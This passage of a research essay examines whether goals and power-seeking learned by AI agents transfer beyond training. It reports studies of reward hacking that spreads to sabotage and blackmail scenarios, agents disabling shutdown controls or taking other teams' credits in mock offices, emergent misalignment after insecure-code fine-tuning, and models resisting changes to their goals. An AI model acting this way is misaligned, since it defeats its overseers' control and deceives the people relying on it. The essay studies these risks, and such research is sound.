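Good results on real work may not show that skills learned in artificial tasks carry over. Developers also pay professionals to write realistic training exercises in law, finance, design and many other fields, and they rarely disclose what these cover. A model that draws a good floor plan for a client after practising on hundreds of them has shown near transfer at most. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. The 206 tasks in GDPx came from 14 specialist data companies, part of an industry that also sells training material to AI developers.

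Suppose, for example, that a model's training includes exercises in architecture and web design but none in music or animation, and that each pair makes up half of a test.

| Projects | Practised in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and web design | Yes | 15% | 55% |
| Music and animation | No | 15% | 25% |
| All | – | 15% | 40% |

The overall score rises by 25 points. If the general benefit of training was the same in every field, 10 of those points came from transfer and the other 15 from direct practice in half the fields. The bottom row alone would look the same if all 25 points, or none, came from transfer.

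The question would be much closer to settled if developers published which kinds of work each model had practised, its scores in each field, and the same model's scores before RL, with the same software and budget. Without the pre-RL scores, a gain from better pretraining or a more generous set-up could be mistaken for transfer from exercises. A developer could run a stronger test by announcing in advance that it was leaving a whole field out of training, and then publishing the results in that field. No leading developer is known to have done this for a flagship model.

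The closest evidence is a statement from Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models did, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built for controlling robots. This is some of the better evidence that a language model's skills extend beyond the tasks it trained on, but the word "explicit" leaves open how similar those tasks were to the robot tasks.

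Models may become competent in the world even without far transfer. A model that has practised bookkeeping doesn't need far transfer to keep books, and a developer that trained a model on every common job would largely satisfy the first of the four conditions by direct practice. Transfer would still determine how well the model did at tasks it hadn't practised. Taking power from people is presumably one of those tasks, although the training may well already include skills it might require, such as negotiation, persuasion and hacking.

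## Do goals and instrumental behaviour transfer along with the skill?

Skill at negotiation, persuasion or hacking is dangerous mainly when a system has some reason to use it against people. Researchers can learn little about such reasons from tests of competence. To find out what goal an agent has learned, they have to put it in a new situation where goals that earned the same reward in training lead to different actions.

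### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that other researchers had used to test skill. During training, the coin was in its usual place at the far right, beside a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent had kept its skill without learning the intended goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

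In training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, and going right is presumably easier to learn. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so it is hard to say what the agent's goal was, even in this simple game.

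An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided lava and monsters better.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. But this fix works only if someone knows which two goals to separate. The agent in the 2023 test had trained on 100,000 different levels but learned nothing about the coin from that variety, because the coin's placement was the same in all of them.

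A second game bears more directly on the worry that agents will accumulate resources. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had become something like a goal in itself, much as effort, in Eisenberger's account, becomes rewarding by regularly coming before food. This is a small example of Ngo's suggestion that an agent rewarded for accumulating resources might go on accumulating them elsewhere. However, the agent had only learned to collect keys, and nothing suggests that it would have hoarded any other useful object.

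### What 108 maze agents preferred

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied learned goals on a larger scale. Their agents saw a picture of a small maze containing an object, such as a red cross, and earned a reward for reaching it, minus a small penalty for each move. The 12 possible objects combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents each learned to reach one object. Copies of these agents then learned to reach a second object, producing another 96 agents.

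Brown and Young then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

To test whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

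P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If A's score is 200 points higher, for example, the agent should reach it first about 76% of the time. A single list of scores can fit the agent's choices only if those choices are roughly consistent, meaning that an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds also prefers crosses to diamonds. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's more frequent choice in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct 89.7% of the time. This average also covers 190 other agents, most of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

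Several patterns bear on how goals transfer:

- **Early goals persisted.** An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds afterwards.
- **Old goals could block new ones.** An agent that learned a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.
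- **Some features mattered more than others.** Shape usually counted for more than colour, and the cross counted for most.
- **Varied training widened what agents pursued.** Agents whose training had included more colours and shapes went after more kinds of object, although most agents still ignored most objects.

Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on one goal, the model gives:

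Value of another object / value of the goal = similarity(object, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

Brown and Young estimated the similarities by fitting them to the agents' choices. By their estimates, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross 63% as much as the red one, and a red diamond 29% as much. Across all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred 88% of the time by one measure and 79% by another. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 77% and 72% of the time, so the earlier stage mattered. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full model.

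These results make it harder to argue that goals disappear when an agent leaves its training. They also suggest that a learned goal extends to objects that resemble the original target, which is how Thorndike thought skills transfer. But a network could rank objects consistently without having much of a goal, just by heading for whichever one looks most like its old target. The mazes contained nothing to gather or protect and nobody who might switch the agent off, so they could not reveal instrumental behaviour. Episodes lasted at most 200 moves, so a goal could extend to more kinds of object but not to longer periods. Brown and Young also used one type of network and trained each agent only once, and the importance of shape may be specific to that type.

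### From insecure code to hostile answers

Language models also go through several stages of training, and a narrow later stage can change their behaviour well outside its subject. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a small set of examples of code with security flaws. According to *人工知能* (2026), Nature Asia's press notice about the resulting paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

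*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two of their controls, which help explain the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so flawed code alone was not enough. The effect seems to depend on what writing such code implies about the writer.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not cause it. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

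Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a single subject, it became more broadly misaligned, even though the reward gave it no examples to copy. They think the model had already learned malicious characters in pretraining, when it learned to imitate many kinds of writer. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so rewarding bad advice strengthens the character and makes its other behaviour more likely too.

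They supported this explanation by examining GPT-4o's internal activity. One pattern, which was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters, increased in all the broadly misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models improved their answers. Some of the reasoning models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or similar role.

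The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% in a model previously trained on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

It remains uncertain how common and how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold, and can count a loss of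 ability as misalignment. The 20% figure is therefore best read as the rate on one set of questions.

Emergent misalignment is striking evidence of transfer, but the trait that transfers is closer to a character than to a goal. In most of these tests, the model gives only a single reply. If it writes that AI should rule over people, the test does not show whether it would take any step towards that or retain the idea in its next conversation.

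### Cheating that spreads

Developers often reward cheating by accident. Reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, is common when models learn from programming tasks. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on tasks with such flaws. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

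Jose and Stastny then reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about the loopholes. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, two of which concern instrumental behaviour directly. In one scenario, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the other, the model works for a trading firm and can frame a colleague so that the firm gives the model more money to manage.

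Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it was lower in models trained with the loopholes closed. This is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the change, rather than RL or programming practice in general. Because the researchers pointed out the loopholes, the experiment doesn't show how often models would start cheating on their own.

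Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a remedy called inoculation prompting, didn't stop it from cheating but brought its misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. As with the educational code, the effects of the behaviour depended on what it implied. Inoculation prompting had also worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, but a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

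Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first training the model on about 56,000 generated documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about a behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will learn from practising that behaviour.

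Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that cheating carried over less widely to other misbehaviour. They trained one copy of a model in the o3-mini family with a lax grader and another with a strict one. The copy with the lax grader attempted to cheat about 80% of the time and the other almost never, yet both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. The cheating model did become more deceptive. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI's main test measures malicious or illegal suggestions in answers to questions, while Jose and Stastny gave their models an opportunity to misbehave in long scenarios.

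*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes four "vulnerability games" in which a model could get more reward by exploiting a loophole. The loopholes were behaving safely only when it seemed to be under test, copying text to satisfy an automatic measure, altering a score it had access to, and exaggerating how sure it was of its answers. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The exploits transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways", and also to other models trained on the first model's answers. In several cases, they were harder to remove when a model had learned them through RL than when it had copied them.

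We would expect limited transfer if a model learns both a particular trick and something more general, such as looking for what the scorer checks. The general part is more worrying because it would apply wherever there is a scorer. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rewarded for milder cheating occasionally rewrote the program that calculated their reward, without any further training.

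### Does RL make models talk about power?

A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues gives some reason to expect instrumental behaviour. They define a situation's power as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and prove that in many environments the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead to situations with more power. But the theorem applies to the best possible strategies, and training may not produce anything like them.

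Some early experiments with language models fit the prediction. According to Ngo and colleagues, models trained to maximise their score in text-based social games took more power-seeking actions than other models. But the games may simply have rewarded power, so this doesn't show that the habit would continue outside them.

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval to test whether RL makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks describe situations in which a model might avoid shutdown, copy itself, hide what it is doing or deceive people, and another model judges the reply. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used this test to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. The RL stage rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how often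 the replies contained instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| End of RL | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in RL followed by a fall. The fall is much better supported. Most of the rise happened before RL began, and the further increase by step 200 was six tasks out of 76, with lower rates at most of the steps in between. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after learning from examples to 22.4% at the end of RL.

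The judging was unreliable. At step 200, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of replies, about as often as if both had ignored the text. By the end, they agreed on 88%. Alparslan and colleagues also cut replies off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). If RL made the model reason for longer, some replies may have ended before it proposed any action, which would lower the rate.

The result still counts against the idea that any RL on artificial tasks makes a model more inclined to seek power. But a model has no reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown when solving a mathematics problem, so RL on such problems may not be the kind of training to worry about. A closer test would track power-seeking as a model undergoes RL on long tasks where having more resources helps.

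### Shortcuts at work

Writing about a shutdown is also different from tampering with one. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models as agents on seven realistic office and computing jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team or disabling a control that was about to shut down a machine. The prompt never suggested the shortcut, but the agents took it in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

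The researchers changed one condition at a time, with 210 attempts in each version.

| Version of the job | Attempts in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Agent told it is under observation | 2.9% |
| Rules vague | 6.7% |
| Success critical | 1.9% |
| Success critical, with existential stakes | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted | 8.1% |
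| Shortcut permitted but useless for the job | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Eighteen of the 86 cases broke no rule, because they come from the two versions that permitted the shortcut. But the rate in the five versions that clearly forbade it was also 5.1%.

The rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts at rates of about 17% and accounted for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. When the official procedure for one job left a team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

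In a follow-up where a procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Reminding them of the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an official way to report that they were stuck.

These were mock workplaces, but developers have also reported models exceeding their intended access while trying to complete a task. Ngo and colleagues mention one such case, involving an OpenAI model.

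### Goals, roles or getting the job done?

An agent that disables a shutdown control may have learned to value staying on, may be imitating rebellious machines from fiction in its training data, or may only be trying to finish its task. How it would behave if the situation changed depends on which explanation is correct.

An agent that valued resources or survival for their own sake should take them even when they don't help with the task. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents almost never did. They took a permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 attempts when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it was not. The keys-and-chests agent, by contrast, collected keys it could not use. It had learned everything from one game in which keys were always worth having, whereas a language model has read about many situations in which credits or running time are useless.

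The best evidence that a language model will protect a learned goal comes from a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. As Ngo and colleagues describe it, Claude models planned beyond the current training episode to stop developers from changing their goals. This suggests that a model's goals can extend beyond a single task. But the models did not learn these goals from games or exercises, and their training data could have included descriptions of AI systems that behave this way.

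Imitation of roles explains emergent misalignment well, including the effect of the educational framing, the "bad boy" reasoning and how easily a few good examples reversed the damage. It explains the results from the office jobs less well. A model playing a dangerous AI from fiction should respond to drama, but raising the stakes made no difference. A habit of playing roles could, however, be too deep for the wording of a prompt to affect. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned that the situation might be a test, though a model could suspect this without writing it down.

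Over-literal pursuit of the task fits the office results best. Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect. A review of the transcripts found that in 83 of the 86 cases the agent took a shortcut aimed at completing the job, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may have an even simpler explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a well-known experiment reported high rates of sabotage, but a follow-up traced much of it to unclear instructions about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

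Only the first of the three requires that a goal from training has transferred and widened. So the fourth condition can hold in a limited way without the third, as when a model breaks a rule to complete the job someone has just given it. Once the job is done, the model has no further use for the credits. If its job were to make a company grow for ten years, the same habit could lead to instrumental behaviour on a much larger scale, but the large goal would have come from its instructions, not its training.

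## How much can evidence about people and animals tell us about machines?

Direct evidence about what AI systems pursue is only a few years old, and much of it comes from toy mazes and mock offices. Psychologists have studied transfer in people and animals for more than a century, so their findings would help a lot if they applied to machines.

Researchers have also studied people and animals for longer than any other general agents. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that expectations of AGI should rest much more on natural intelligence than they do now. He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its surroundings for its own benefit in almost any situation, including very unfamiliar ones. Such an agent would need to motivate itself and revise its own plans, and the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. In his view, nobody should expect perfect behaviour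 from AGI, because nobody expects it from people or trained animals.

But Minai also predicts that AGI agents will be deeply alien. He expects that they will be able to copy their minds and won't age as animals do, and that their senses and needs may resemble no animal's. He wants developers to build them more like animals partly so that people can understand them, which implies that agents built in other ways may be quite different. Justifying the comparison therefore requires evidence that people and machines learn alike.

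Some evidence comes from *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025), in which 305 people and 305 simple neural networks took the same lessons. Each learner memorised where six imaginary plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The winter position was always at the same angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise. The learners then studied six new plants, for which the angle was either the same as before or different by 30° or 180°, before returning to the first six.

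Both people and networks did better on the new plants when the new angle was closer to the old one. But when they returned to the first plants, both were more likely to use the second angle by mistake if it was only 30° from the first. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports similar interference in human brains and a network. The pattern also fits the language-model agents, whose laboratory work suffered more from training in household chores than from training in Sokoban. However, a 180° change reduced accuracy about four times as much in the networks as in people.

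Varied training also helps both kinds of learner. Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor (2024), in *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, found that people who had practised several routes on a grid were better at reaching new targets than people who had practised one. In *Spacing effect improves generalization in biological and artificial systems* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), varying the training helped fruit flies learning about smells and networks learning to classify images, although too much variation made the networks worse. All of these tests involved near transfer. They suggest that overlap and variety matter in both brains and networks, but they can't show how far a large model will generalise.

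### Seven hours and 13,000 years

OpenAI's robot hand practised for about 13,000 simulated years, roughly 16 million times as long as a typical seven-hour brain-training course. Training that does nothing for people in seven hours might do a great deal if it lasted that long.

The hand spent all that time on one cube, however, and a long run is not necessarily a broad one. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the number of tasks, the number of environments and the average number of attempts at each combination of the two. If every combination gets the same number of attempts, then:

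Total attempts = tasks × environments × attempts per combination

A million attempts could mean 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks in each of 10 environments, or a million attempts at one task in one environment. The results with monkeys and CoinRun suggest that repeating one task in one environment would teach much less that carries over.

Recent training sets are broader than a brain-training course. *EnvSched* (2026) lists several public ones for language-model agents, including one with 85 environments and 953 tasks, one with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios, and one with 1,000 environments. For more general RL, *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes a collection of about 15,000 environments from 146 software libraries, but notes that some libraries contain many closely related tasks. Leading developers keep most of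 their environments private. Epoch AI, which interviewed 18 people in the industry, reports that these companies have widened the range of tasks while spending more on RL, and that without diverse tasks much of the extra computing power could be wasted.

Some of the human evidence comes from years of practice rather than short courses. The market children in India had done sums at work for years, and the grandmasters had played chess for years, yet both groups struggled when the setting changed. These cases are a fair test of long, narrow practice, but there has been no fair test of long, broad practice in people, except perhaps at school. The null results are a reason to doubt that training on one game will make a model generally capable, but they are a poor guide to training on thousands of different tasks.

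### Trainees who were already agents

Everyone in these experiments could already make plans and pursue goals before the first session. An extra meal every day will not make an adult taller, even though growth depends on food. Similarly, an experiment in which ten hours of a game add nothing to an adult's initiative is weak evidence about how initiative arises in a system that starts with none.

Minai traces agency to inherited drives such as hunger, curiosity and self-preservation, and he calls language models passive because they lack these drives. If he is right, the animals in every experiment already had drives that a machine would have to get from training.

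This objection seems to me close to decisive for agents trained from scratch, since every person or animal psychologists have studied already had goals when the study began.

The objection is weaker for language models. They have already learned from human writing to imitate people who make plans, so RL adds to an existing tendency, as brain training does in people. But a model's tendencies seem much easier to change than a person's, as emergent misalignment and its quick reversal showed. No known course of exercises changes an adult's character so quickly, so training that has small effects on people may have larger effects on a model.

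### Knowledge from reading

The failures of captive-bred animals in the wild are weak evidence that a language model will fail outside the exercises it was trained on. A ferret raised in a cage had no way of knowing what a coyote was, but a language model was also trained on text about coyotes, contracts, bank accounts and shutting down computers.

Minai calls this kind of knowledge second-hand "book learning" and says it often fails on simple tasks. Since he wrote that in May 2025, models have mastered unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and matched professionals on many freelance projects, but some of their failures still fit his description. Claude must have read a good deal about haggling before it ran the office shop, but customers easily talked it into discounts.

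People also know many things they fail to use, like the students who needed a hint to apply the general's story to the tumour. On this point, experiments with people are a better guide to language models than experiments with animals. The human results are a reason to test whether a model will use what it has read without a hint, as well as whether it has the knowledge.

### Sudoku and school algebra

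Teachers can tell people why a method works, but an animal or a game-playing agent usually learns only from the results of its actions. To study how much people can do with an explanation, Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, taught a Sudoku technique to 271 American adults who were new to the puzzle. A tutorial showed one example step by step without stating a general rule. Participants then practised on 25 similar puzzles, with an explanation after each mistake, and took a test of 64 puzzles, most of which differed from the practice puzzles in the digits, the position of the answer, or whether it lay in a highlighted row or column. The median time for the whole study was 47 minutes.

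Only 88 people mastered the technique during practice, most of them within ten puzzles, but they transferred it very well. New digits made no detectable difference to their performance. Switching between rows and columns slowed them by about a quarter at first, but this effect soon faded. Most of the people who didn't master the technique ended up guessing between two digits.

Forty people had taken neither algebra nor geometry at high school, and none of them mastered the technique. Nam and McClelland suggest that formal education helps people learn to reason this systematically. But they did not assign anyone to algebra lessons, and people who find such puzzles easy may be more likely to take mathematics. The two courses together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

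A neural network designed for Sudoku needed around 100,000 presentations of 300 practice puzzles, and then failed completely when the digits changed. In an earlier version of the study, *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland rebuilt the network to treat all digits alike. The rebuilt network handled new digits almost perfectly and could learn from 25 different puzzles, but it still needed 40,000 presentations.

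If schooling explains much of people's success, we shouldn't expect the same success from an agent that learns only from a score. Language models are trained on text that includes algebra textbooks, and they can follow a written explanation, so they are more like the schooled participants than the Sudoku network, even though the RL that follows pretraining often supplies only a score. Evidence from educated adults is therefore more relevant to pretrained models, and evidence from animals is more relevant to agents trained from scratch.

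### The evolutionary analogy

None of these experiments tested whether a small goal can grow into a large one. Ngo uses human evolution to address this question in *AGI safety from first principles*. Humans evolved in a fairly limited environment, and selection never significantly favoured people who cared about events on the other side of the world or several centuries ahead. Yet many people now spend their lives trying to change the world through science, business or politics, and some hope to influence the next thousand years. Ngo concludes that AI systems might also develop large goals without being trained on them.

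The analogy shows that a process that rewards only local success can produce minds with worldwide ambitions, but not that it usually does. Many human goals stay small, such as Ngo's example of getting a coffee. He also points out that no one had to plan over centuries for humanity to conquer the world, because many people each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further.

One objection is that evolution was unlike training in a narrow domain. Our ancestors had to find food, raise children and deal with rivals in the same physical world that people now hope to change. Ngo himself attributes human intelligence to the demands of an open-ended environment. The analogy is therefore more relevant to a model trained on years of varied, realistic work than to one trained on the game Snake.

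Culture may also explain much of what people can do. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain makes two small learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He treats one brain update as at least equal to a whole generation of selection, so the figure is very rough.

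Pope's more important point is that each person learns afresh from the world they grow up in, rather than being trained by evolution in one environment and then released into another. Someone who wants to end malaria worldwide grew up with maps, news and stories about people who changed history, and may have learned that large goal from them rather than by expanding a smaller one. On this view, modern and ancestral humans are like two separate training runs, so the difference between them is not evidence that goals widen when a trained system moves to a new setting.

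This is a strong objection to Ngo's use of the analogy, but it is only partly reassuring. Language models learn from the same culture, so they could acquire worldwide goals from pretraining even if goals learned in exercises never widen. Pope also goes too far in concluding that evolution has no bearing on AI. Supporting that conclusion would require a good understanding of how human culture took off, which researchers still disagree about.

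Carlsmith notes another difference between evolution and AI training in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn values, whereas training adjusts an AI system's network directly. He considers ways to make the analogy closer but reaches no firm view on what it would predict.

Finally, human evolution is a single case. The only species with human-level intelligence developed worldwide ambitions, so the rate is one in one among such species but one in millions among all species. Nobody knows which comparison is right for AI, so we can't use the analogy to estimate a probability.

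### Weighing the evidence for each condition

The evidence about people and animals deserves different weight for each of the four conditions.

| Condition | Weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Competence transfers | Heavy on what helps transfer, light on how much occurs | Overlap and variety matter in both kinds of learner, but direct tests of models are a better guide to the amount |
| Disposition transfers | Light | Habits of effort can spread between tasks, but every trainee was already an agent |
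| The goal transfers and widens | None from the training experiments, light from evolution | The experiments did not test whether goals widen, and evolution is one disputed case |
| Instrumental behaviour follows | None | People and animals inherit drives that machines need not have |

People do gather money and influence as means to other ends, which may make the last row seem too strict. But Ngo notes that evolution also gave people a drive towards power itself, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence-seeking comes from reasoning about larger goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have no such inherited drive, because natural selection did not shape them to survive, grow and reproduce, and that any goals they form serve the goal a user has given them.

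That is a good reason not to infer from a rat's fear of death that a model will resist being switched off. It doesn't weaken the argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an inherited drive. Human behaviour could also influence a language model more directly, because the model learns from writing that describes many people protecting themselves and seeking power.
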